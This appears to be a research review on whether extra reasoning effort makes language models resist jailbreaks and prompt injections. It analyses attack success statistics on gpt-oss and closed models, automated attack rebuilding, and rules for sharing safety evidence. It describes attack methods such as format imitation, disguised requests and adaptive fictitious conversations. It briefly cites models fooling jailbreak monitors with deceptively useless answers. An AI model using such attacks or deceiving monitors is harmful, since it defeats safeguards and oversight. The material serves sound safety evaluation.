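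The main experiments use a gradient attack. The attacker uses the model's weights to calculate how to change each pixel to make a chosen wrong answer more likely, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. A cap limits the total change to any pixel. The researchers attacked three related models that had received different amounts of adversarial training and counted the steps needed to succeed, up to 100. They tested four images, with questions about colour, shape and texture.

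For extra compute, they told the model to trust a true description of the picture over the image itself, and repeated the description up to five times. With the larger cap, the average number of steps needed was:

| Model | Adversarial training | No description | Description once | Description five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
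| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The heavily trained model gained far more than the others, as the hypothesis predicts. But about two-thirds of its gain came from adding the description once. The remaining rise, from 50.8 to 63.2, is within the margin of error, so the evidence that repetition helped is weak. Repeating a sentence in the prompt also gives a model more text to process without making it reason for longer.

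A second experiment is closer to OpenAI's. It uses the 200 altered images that OpenAI's vision model often mislabelled even at the highest compute. The researchers asked five models to classify the images with and without written reasoning.

| Model | Adversarial training | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% | 0.042 |
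| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% | 0.0046 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0% | 73.0% | 0.0045 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 27.0% | 27.5% | 0.79 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 13.0% | 18.0% | 0.013 |

The paper concludes that only the adversarially trained models benefited significantly, at a significance threshold of 0.01. At the more common threshold of 0.05, LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B also benefited significantly. The adversarially trained models still gained more, but the contrast is less sharp than the conclusion suggests. The two largest models chose from 1,000 labels instead of 30, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the other models.

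The sixth model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, is a reasoning model, and the researchers used budget forcing on it, averaging 30 runs at each reasoning length. Thousands of tokens of reasoning helped little until they retrained the model's image-processing component on altered images, after which longer reasoning gave significant gains. However, some retrained versions that started out more accurate on altered images gained less from reasoning. The researchers suggest that training had already provided most of the available benefit, which complicates the idea that the most robust models always gain the most.

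All of these gradient attacks alter images. QwQ-32B's weights are public, so outsiders could also test it with a version of OpenAI's soft-token attack, which used gradients against text.

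## gpt-oss as a substitute for OpenAI's closed models

The twelve models that Wu and colleagues tested came from other companies, whose safety training may differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI has released two reasoning models that anyone can download, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which are probably the closest proxies for its closed models that outsiders will get. But when researchers have run the same attacks on gpt-oss and on a closed OpenAI model, the success rates have often differed by 50 percentage points or more.

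### What the models share

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained both models to reason with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those it used for o3. It also used deliberative alignment, as it had for its o-series models. The average reasoning trace is longer at higher effort settings. Users can read the whole trace, which OpenAI says it did not directly train to look acceptable. The smaller model needs 16 GB of memory and the larger one fits on a single 80 GB GPU, so a university team can keep a copy that never changes.

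OpenAI compared both models with o4-mini. The table gives the share of tests each model passed.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks, non-violent crime | 97.9% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Known jailbreaks, violence | 98.3% | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| Keeping the system prompt secret | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Refusing to say a phrase the system prompt forbids | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |
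| Keeping a password secret | 96.5% | 94.7% | 98.2% |

gpt-oss and o4-mini did about equally well against known jailbreaks, but gpt-oss was weaker when a user's instructions conflicted with the system prompt. gpt-oss-120b failed to protect its system prompt in 16.8% of tests, compared with 0.7% for o4-mini. Similar training methods evidently did not make the models equally robust, and OpenAI says it needs more research to explain the gap.

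The gpt-oss model card reports maths and coding scores at all three reasoning effort levels but only one jailbreak score per model and category. It therefore doesn't show whether higher reasoning effort makes gpt-oss harder to jailbreak.

### Two attacks that higher effort did not stop

*Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested jailbreaks on gpt-oss at low, medium and high effort. Two of its attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time at every level, although the models refused nearly all the same requests without an attack. One attack imitates the model's internal format, and the other rewords a harmful request to look like a harmless one.

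This is good evidence that higher effort does not protect gpt-oss against every attack. The attack that imitates the format is weaker evidence about whether normal reasoning protects a model, because the attack interferes with the reasoning and might defeat short and long traces equally. Chen and colleagues give success rates and harm scores for each effort level but no token counts.

An attack that imitates a model's format might not work on a closed service. Anyone running gpt-oss controls all the text the model reads, including the special markers that separate the parts of a conversation. A closed provider adds those markers itself and can remove any that a customer types, so Chen and colleagues left one of their four attacks out of their tests on closed models. They left out another because it uses gradients, which require the model's weights. They kept the two that had exceeded 85%,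 one of which imitates the format. The paper describes that attack in one place as needing the markers and in another as needing only ordinary text.

When they also removed the markers from prompts to gpt-oss-20b, the attack they had left out because of the markers almost never worked. The stronger attack that imitates the format still succeeded 85% of the time according to StrongREJECT's grader, 50% according to a second grader and 24% according to a third. Removing the markers clearly helps against some attacks, but how much protection is still missing depends heavily on the grader.

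On 100 harmful requests, the two stronger attacks succeeded 33% and 47% of the time against GPT-5. These rates are not comparable with the 85% for gpt-oss, because that figure averages four graders and the GPT-5 test used only one. The StrongREJECT harm score allows a fairer comparison. On the same 100 requests, the attacks averaged 57 and 73 out of 100 against gpt-oss-120b on a hosted service, and 20 and 23 against GPT-5.

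GPT-5 may be less robust than these scores suggest. Chen and colleagues limited each response to 1,000 generated tokens. If that limit included hidden reasoning, GPT-5 may sometimes have reached it before starting its answer. OpenAI's filters could also have stopped some attacks. The results show that related attacks can work on a closed model, but they aren't broken down by reasoning effort, so the finding that effort made no difference applies only to gpt-oss.

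### An average of 9% and a worst case of 82%

A broader test makes gpt-oss-120b look much safer. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran 30 published jailbreaks on ten models, using software that rebuilds attacks from papers. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public collection, and GPT-4o graded all the responses. The attacks succeeded against gpt-oss-120b 9.13% of the time on average, and 15 never worked. But one succeeded 82% of the time and another 51.1%.

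Those two attacks account for nearly half of the average, contributing 133 of the roughly 274 percentage points that the 30 rates add up to. The other 28 attacks average only 5%. But an attacker would not choose from the list at random, and one who knew about the strongest attack could expect it to work on about four requests in five.

The average also depends on which attacks the researchers include. Adding ten attacks that never work would lower it from 9.1% to 6.8% without making the model any safer. In Nguyen and colleagues' own tests, which used their version of the StrongREJECT grader, the average success rate across eight attacks fell slightly, from 26.8% to 24.7%, when they included requests sent without any attack.

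An average can also hide the effect of reasoning effort. Suppose high effort cut the strongest attack's success rate from 82% to 41% and left the other 29 unchanged. The average would fall only 1.4 points, from 9.1% to 7.8%, and a tester might dismiss the change as noise. The 15 attacks that already fail every time can't show any benefit from more reasoning. Fang and colleagues give one rate for each attack and model, so their results don't show whether effort helps against the two strongest attacks. It might, because both disguise the purpose of the request, and high effort helped gpt-oss-120b recognise harmful requests that Fu and colleagues had scattered through long texts.

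Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than the 9% average. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) used a program that builds a fictitious conversation around a harmful request and revises it according to a grader's score. The program got a nearly complete harmful answer from gpt-oss-120b on 40% of 50 requests within ten attempts per request, and on 90% within 100 attempts. These figures are not directly comparable with the 9% average because Fang and colleagues used different requests and a different grader.

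### Sending the same attacks to closed models

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took 40 attacks that had received the maximum harm score of 5 on gpt-oss-120b and sent them unchanged to closed models. A score of 4 means a nearly complete harmful answer.

| Model | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
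| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 5.0% |

The researchers chose the 40 jailbreaks because they scored 5 on gpt-oss-120b, but only seven scored 5 on GPT-5. The grader was also gpt-oss-120b, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring attempts tends to keep ones the grader scored too high by mistake. Still, a 70% success rate without adaptation makes gpt-oss useful for finding jailbreaks that work on GPT-5.

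An attack's failure on gpt-oss is much weaker evidence that it will fail on a closed model. In Fang and colleagues' test, one jailbreak never worked on gpt-oss-120b but succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5.1. Attacks that put the request into a formal structure, such as code, had an average success rate of 2.1% on gpt-oss-120b and 65.2% on GPT-5.1. Across all 30 attacks, the average success rate on GPT-5.1 was 29.5%, and a researcher who used gpt-oss-120b as a proxy would have estimated about a third of that.

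For prompt injection, the proxy is wrong in the opposite direction. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write injections against gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort. They trained one attacker against the ordinary model and two against versions with added defences. Each attacker wrote 100 injections, which the researchers tested unchanged on several models at two effort levels. An attack succeeded if the model's first tool call used the attacker's tool. Each cell in the table lists the three attackers' success rates in the same order.

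| Target | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 98%, 99%, 99% | 47%, 97%, 82% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4%, 4%, 4% | 0%, 2%, 3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 45%, 28%, 40% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69%, 59%, 69% | 72%, 91%, 74% |

All three attacks succeeded less often at medium effort than at low effort on both gpt-oss-20b and Luna. But Luna's success rates fell by only one to four attacks in 100, which could be due to chance, and GPT-5 already resisted every attack at low effort, so it could not improve. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one attack succeeded much more often at medium effort, so gpt-oss would have been a misleading proxy for that model.

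The low attack success rates on OpenAI's closed models do not measure how well those models would resist an attacker that adapts to them. When Shilov and colleagues trained an attacker directly against Luna, it succeeded 40% of the time at low effort and 36% at medium.

### How the attacker's training changes the effort effect

The fall from 98% to 47% on gpt-oss-20b is weaker evidence that reasoning protects the model than it looks, because the attacker was trained at low effort and its injections may have fitted that setting better. Shilov and colleagues also trained an attacker against the same model at medium effort, and its success rate was 98% at low effort and 95% at medium.

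A tester with only the first attacker would conclude that medium effort halves the success rate, while one with only the second would conclude that it hardly matters. The researchers also changed the easier model that each attacker practised on, so the effort setting may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the comparison suggests that a frozen attacker can make extra reasoning look far more protective than it would be against an attacker who adapts. This is a serious concern for tests of closed models, and gpt-oss lets researchers investigate it without paying a provider for every attempt.

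### Right direction, wrong size

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much high reasoning effort protects a closed model against a certain attack. On gpt-oss, the attack succeeds 40% of the time at low effort and 20% at high effort. The researcher can afford only a small test of the closed model, at low effort, in which the attack succeeds 5% of the time.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
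| Proxy | 40% | 20% |
| Closed model, as predicted from the proxy | 5% | 2.5% |
| Closed model, true rate | 5% | 4% |

High reasoning effort lowers the attack success rate on both gpt-oss and the closed model, but by half on gpt-oss and only a fifth on the closed model. A developer who relied on the gpt-oss result would expect 250 of 10,000 attacks to succeed at high effort, when 400 actually would.

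The prediction of 2.5% also assumes that effort lowers both rates by the same proportion. Subtracting the same number of percentage points instead would give minus 15%, which is impossible. The researcher could also compare odds, the number of successes for each failure. The proxy's odds fall from 0.67 to 0.25, and the same proportional fall would take the closed model from 5% to about 1.9%. The proxy's results don't show which method is right.

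Shilov and colleagues trained an attacker against Luna. When effort rose from low to medium, the attacker's success rate fell from 98% to 87% on gpt-oss-20b and from 40% to 36% on Luna. The proportional falls are almost identical, at 11% and 10%, but the odds of success fell by a factor of about seven on gpt-oss-20b and 1.2 on Luna. With only 100 goals, the fall on Luna could be chance.

Researchers are tempted to rely on a proxy that shows large effects, because these take far fewer attempts to detect than small ones. By the sample-size formula used earlier, distinguishing 40% from 20% takes about 80 attempts at each setting, while distinguishing 5% from 4% takes about 6,700.

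### Tests of a credible proxy

A proxy is more credible if its developer used the same training methods as for the closed model, but models trained the same way can still be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small models and measured how often each failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. When two models shared the same initial training run and differed only in the order of their later training examples, their failure rates had a correlation of 0.984. When the initial runs used the same data but different random seeds, the correlation fell to 0.811, and the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs.

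The models in that study had only a billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. But gpt-oss and o3 differ in far more than a random seed, so they are unlikely to have exactly the same weaknesses. Broad patterns may carry over better. Chang and colleagues found that the prompts most effective at breaking one model broke its counterpart only about 7% less often.

The proxy should also have the same kind of effort control, and testers should check token counts to make sure it works. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b ran at medium effort whatever level they requested. Anyone who missed this would have compared medium effort with medium effort and found no difference.

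Tests of gpt-oss and the closed model need to use the same requests, attack prompts, number of attempts, output limit and grader. Three graders gave success rates of 85%, 50% and 24% for the same attack on a single model, so a change of grader could easily be mistaken for a difference between models. Filters are harder to match because gpt-oss comes without one.

The most informative test is whether the proxy predicts results on the closed model. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that, among 20 open-weight models, those with more similar internal representations tended to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. Outsiders can't see a closed model's representations, so they have to compare behaviour. They could run a set of public attacks on both models at low and high effort, then rank the attacks by how much high effort reduced their success. Spearman's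 rank correlation measures the agreement:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of attacks and *d* is the difference between an attack's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are opposite. An invented example with five attacks shows how it works:

| Attack | Fall on proxy | Fall on closed model | Ranks | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 points | 6 points | 1 and 2 | 1 |
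| B | 20 points | 8 points | 2 and 1 | 1 |
| C | 12 points | 3 points | 3 and 3 | 0 |
| D | 5 points | 0 points | 4 and 5 | 1 |
| E | 1 point | 1 point | 5 and 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. The proxy predicts quite well which attacks extra reasoning will weaken, but it greatly exaggerates how much most of them weaken. Five attacks are too few to rely on, because random orderings would agree at least this well one time in 15. A useful test would need perhaps 20 or more attacks, not counting those that fail completely on both models at low effort.

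### How the available proxies compare

gpt-oss is the only substitute that shares OpenAI's training methods and has the same named effort levels as many of OpenAI's closed models. It has a mixed record at predicting their robustness. It was a good source of jailbreaks for GPT-5, but results on it overstated GPT-5.1's robustness to published jailbreaks and greatly overstated GPT-5's vulnerability to injections. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, is better for finding attacks. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found that 72% of its attacks worked on gpt-oss-20b, but only 24% worked in the other direction.

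DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen models do worse on the first two tests, because their developers used different safety training and Wu and colleagues had to force the length of their reasoning traces externally. Their results may still predict some closed-model behaviour better than gpt-oss does. The jailbreak that succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5.1 and never on gpt-oss-120b worked every time on Qwen3-14B. But the 30 attacks had an average success rate of 71.4% on Qwen3-14B, more than twice their average on GPT-5.1, so Qwen3-14B would have been a poor guide to GPT-5.1's overall robustness.

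The strongest open-weight reasoning models of late 2026 are closer in ability to OpenAI's current models than gpt-oss, which dates from August 2025, is. But they come from other developers, and there is less evidence about how well results on them predict results on closed models. Yin and colleagues found that the attacker they trained against GPT-5.6-Terra also succeeded against GLM-5.3-flash, a recent Chinese model. That suggests the two models share some weaknesses, but it doesn't show that reasoning effort affects them in the same way. Testing both with the same attacks at several effort levels would be a better check.

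The OpenAI closed models most related to gpt-oss are o3 and o4-mini, so they are the natural ones to compare it with. Once OpenAI has withdrawn both, outsiders will be able to check gpt-oss only against later models, which OpenAI may have trained quite differently.

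## Releasing attacks and sharing evidence: three attempts at a remedy

Researchers use substitutes such as gpt-oss because they lack the original attacks, the original records or enough access to the closed model. Three efforts from 2026 try to supply these. Jailbreak Foundry rebuilds published attacks as code anyone can run. A proposal to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, would require authors to share the evidence for their safety claims, confidentially if necessary. OpenAI has agreed to let four outside organisations work inside the company.

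### Turning papers into working attacks

Jailbreak papers often omit details that affect the results, such as how many times the attacker retries. Fang and colleagues built Jailbreak Foundry to fill these gaps automatically:

1. A planner (Gemini 3 Pro) reads the paper and any code its authors released, then writes a specification, copying the prompt templates word for word.
2. A coder (Claude Sonnet 4.5) writes the attack as a module for a shared library, which handles jobs common to all attacks, such as sending requests and keeping logs.
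3. An auditor (GPT-5.1 Codex) checks the code against the specification and sends it back if anything is missing or different.
4. The system runs the attack under the original paper's conditions, with the same grader where feasible, and compares the two success rates.
5. If the new rate is more than 10 percentage points below the published one, another agent looks for the cause and makes one attempt at a repair.

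Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks, taking 28 minutes on average for each. Of these, 22 had official code and eight had only the paper's text. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but this average understates the differences because results above and below the originals cancel out. The typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points, and the results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it.

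The repair step also raises the average gap, because only attacks that fall short are repaired. Suppose one attack comes out 15 points low and another 15 points high, for an average gap of zero. If a repair brings the first to 5 points low, the average gap becomes +5, even though the code now matches the papers better.

Chance could explain much of the typical gap. If identical code were run twice on 100 requests, and each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, the two success rates would differ by about 5.6 percentage points on average. Changes to hosted models since the original tests could also contribute. Fang and colleagues attribute the largest excess partly to code that ran more reliably than the original, which improved the attack but made it a less exact copy.

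An error of five or six points matters more when matching an old figure than when comparing effort settings, because the same code runs at both settings. Suppose an attack originally succeeded 40% of the time at low effort and 20% at high effort, and the rebuilt version succeeds 34% and 17% of the time. The rebuilt version doesn't match either published figure, but its success rate still halves at high effort. A researcher would go wrong only by comparing the rebuilt attack's 17% with the original's 40%.

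Jailbreak Foundry could run such a comparison by treating effort as one more setting. It saves a record of each attempt, so researchers could also do the paired analysis that may need far fewer attempts. But it can't rebuild most of OpenAI's January 2025 jailbreak tests, because it works from descriptions of attacks and OpenAI did not list the 35 jailbreaks it used.

### Which success rates can be compared

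A faithful copy of an attack can also reproduce the original study's measurement errors. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and the grading validly measures the intended behaviour in both cases. They found that many published comparisons do not meet these conditions.

The first set of Jailbreak Foundry results can't be used to rank the attacks, because each attack was tested with its own paper's requests, target model and definition of success. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 again with the same requests and grader, which produced the averages for gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.1 described earlier. The second set is much easier to compare, but the attacks still get different numbers of tries because each kept its paper's settings. Some generate one prompt, while others generate many and keep the best.

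Because extra tries raise the success rate, an attack that can send 20 prompts would rank far above one with a single equally good prompt. A defender can use the ranking to find the most dangerous complete attack, but it doesn't show which attack has the best prompts.

A comparison of one attack at low and high effort can meet the first condition more easily, since the researcher can hold everything else constant. The grading may still be less accurate at one setting than the other, as in the soup example. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Panfilov and colleagues that models can fool output-based jailbreak monitors with strategically dishonest answers. Such an answer might look like dangerous instructions but be useless, and a model might give more of them at high effort.

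### The NeurIPS proposal

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential safety claims often come with the least reproducible evidence. Papers on ordinary image recognition usually come with code and a fixed test set, while a company's summary of its red-teaming may contain only a few paragraphs. They want NeurIPS to require better evidence for claims about highly capable models.

The rules would apply to normative claims, meaning claims that a model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate. Reviewers would check the abstract, conclusion and policy discussion for such claims, including arguments for deploying the model. The statement "high effort halves jailbreak success" might therefore not be covered on its own, but it would be if the paper added "so developers can safely let the model read untrusted web pages". The boundary is not entirely clear, because Vishwarupe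 and colleagues also say that a claim's likely use matters more than its authors' intentions.

Authors would have to submit a claim inventory listing each safety claim, its scope, the evidence needed to check it, and any uncertainty caused by limited access or changes to the model. For the effort claim, a good entry would list the model snapshot, the attacks, the average number of reasoning tokens at each setting, and whether a safety filter was active.

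Authors would also place each claim in one of three tiers, depending on how much evidence they can share. Suppose a company reports that high effort cut the jailbreak success rate from 20% to 10% and concludes that its model is safe to deploy as an agent at high effort.

| Tier | What the company shares | Who can check it | What the company could claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, grading instructions, the snapshot's name and steps for a rerun | Anyone who can use the snapshot | High effort halved the success rate of these attacks on this snapshot |
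| Controlled | Confidential access for a panel or approved auditors; a public summary, with reasons for what it leaves out | The panel or auditors | The same result, with a statement of what the reviewers examined |
| Restricted | The claim, and the reasons why even confidential review is impossible | Nobody outside the company | Attacks succeeded less often at high effort in internal tests |

With public evidence, the company could use the result to justify deployment, and reviewers could judge the argument as usual. With controlled evidence, the company could still make the argument, but it would be weaker. With restricted evidence, the company could mention the result as background but not use it to justify deployment. NeurIPS would also reject an empirical safety paper whose main result depended on restricted evidence.

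Few jailbreak tests should need the restricted tier, which is meant for cases such as live tests of whether a model can help build weapons. A company could also split its evidence between tiers. For example, OpenAI could have put its arithmetic problems in the public tier and its red-teamers' working jailbreaks in the controlled one.

The proposal can't guarantee a rerun even in the public tier, because the provider may withdraw the snapshot or put a filter around it. Its rules would also apply only to papers submitted to NeurIPS, but companies publish many of their safety claims in system cards and on their own websites.

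### Misuse, secrecy and cost

Publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers as well as researchers, so Vishwarupe and colleagues do not ask anyone to release dangerous material. In their system, a company that keeps its prompts private can still get credit for the result if independent reviewers examine the prompts. Jailbreak Foundry makes its code public. This probably adds little risk for the 22 attacks that already had official code, but more for the eight that did not, because it saves an attacker the work of building them.

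Waiting until developers have fixed a weakness makes publication safer but reduces its scientific value. Researchers can't use an attack that now fails at every effort setting to test whether effort affects robustness. They most need attacks that still work some of the time, but developers have the most reason to keep those private.

For commercial secrets, the proposal follows the ACM's badge system, which lets reviewers examine proprietary material that stays unpublished. However, the proposal allows withholding material from the public because of security, privacy or legal risks, or potential misuse. A company worried only about competition would therefore have to show a legal risk or publish. A company making a claim about effort should have little to hide, since customers can already see the token count for each of their own requests.

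Developers might also train on public tests. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Vishwarupe and colleagues cite, found that no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data. If a model learned to refuse a set of published jailbreaks at every effort setting, a later test with those prompts would show no benefit from reasoning, even if reasoning still helped against new ones. Researchers could check for this by keeping a second set of prompts in the controlled tier and comparing results on the two sets. Jailbreak Foundry also partly addresses the problem, because it can quickly add attacks that appeared after the model's release.

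Confidential review would need people with suitable skills and secure equipment. Vishwarupe and colleagues would share the work among several approved host institutions and introduce the rules in phases. The attacks themselves need not cost much, since under the simple assumptions used earlier, reviewers would need only about 200 attempts at each setting to distinguish 20% from 10%. They would probably spend more time reading disputed answers and checking that the company had supplied everything relevant. Reviewers could save money by reading the company's records instead of rerunning the attacks, but they would learn less about whether the result holds up.

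### Assessors inside OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff will have more access than outside testers usually get (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the first three projects, and Transluce has published its own terms.

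| Organisation | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or human control | Six people for four months, with selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that OpenAI can find and fix problems | Researchers based at OpenAI, using Goodfire's own tools to analyse model internals |
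| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and test runs, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored) | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, their raw reasoning traces, selected tests and past transcripts |

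METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

None of these projects aims to measure how well a model resists jailbreaks or prompt injections at different effort settings. This resistance would be a natural subject for outside assessment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that such assessments should confirm or add evidence to claims about safety measures. Transluce could probably study the question, since it may run some of its own tests on the available models and can read the full traces.

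OpenAI's routine safety tests also can't show whether reasoning effort makes a difference, because they don't compare effort levels. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings used in its products, because these cover most usage, and capability assessments at maximum effort. Testing safety at the lowest setting is cautious if reasoning always protects a model. But the lowest setting is not necessarily the most dangerous, since attacks in Anthropic's browser tests succeeded more often against both models when thinking was on.

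The assessors can publish their findings, with limits. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI will see it first and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce is not taking payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff involved.

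Apollo Research will publish two reports. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, it says OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

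Both groups may say publicly how the restrictions affected their work. Transluce will list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights. They are an improvement because readers can tell whether an evaluator found no problem or was unable to look.

### The dispute over breadth

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says the access it has is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says the assessors have very narrow scopes and only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety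 researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called the September statement "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees beyond those OpenAI has already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

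The critics are right that this is less than Altman promised. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's. In November, the group accepted a narrower arrangement. How much the difference matters depends on what an assessor is trying to find out. Someone looking for unknown problems needs to talk freely to staff, who may know where to look, but someone checking whether high effort halves jailbreak success could do most of that work with the right snapshot, the attacks, the logs and a way to switch off the filters.

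### Inspected evidence and public evidence

An assessor with that access could establish far more than a paying customer could. It could recalculate the success rates, regrade the answers, try new attacks without the filter and read the traces to see how the model reached its refusals. If the assessor then reported that high effort had halved the success rate, the claim would be much more credible than the company's word alone.

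Readers would still have to trust that the assessor was competent and independent, and that the company had shown it the relevant records. If the assessor used a bad grader, no other team could discover this by repeating the work. Anyone can inspect Jailbreak Foundry's code, rerun it and correct mistakes, even though its users have much less access to closed models than the assessor would. Vishwarupe and colleagues make a similar point about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. Two outside institutions evaluated it, but Anthropic redacted key sections of its risk report, and other researchers could not reproduce the safety results.

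Delays before publication can widen this gap. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they are published. This is reasonable for a working jailbreak, but once OpenAI has fixed the weakness, the assessor's records become the main evidence that the attack worked.

A company could let outsiders partly check an inspected result without publishing any jailbreaks. It could release a table with one row per request, giving the outcome and token count at low and high reasoning effort but not the text. Outsiders could then check the statistics and see how much the amount of reasoning changed, but they would still rely on the assessor to confirm the grading.

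### Access under the EU's Code of Practice

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market. They must also publish criteria for choosing among applicants.

These terms would remove two of the main obstacles to testing whether reasoning makes a model more robust, because an evaluator could read the reasoning traces, where available, and attack the versions with the fewest safety measures. The Code also forbids companies from retaliating against these evaluators for their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. Ordinary customers have less protection, since a provider may close their accounts for sending hundreds of jailbreaks. Companies also can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

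However, the Code doesn't give every researcher a right to access. Each company selects its own evaluators, and it need not provide access to a model that counts as similarly safe to one it has already assessed. The access is for studying systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. A team testing whether high effort stops a model from giving such help would have a good case for access, but a team testing the word "pineapple" in a soup recipe would not. The AI Act itself requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with standardised protocols, but it doesn't give outsiders access to do so.

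The Code's access provisions also cover models currently on the market and do not require companies to keep old snapshots available. They could help an approved team replicate OpenAI's January 2025 experiments on a current model, with better access than the public API offers, but not on o1-preview or o1-mini.
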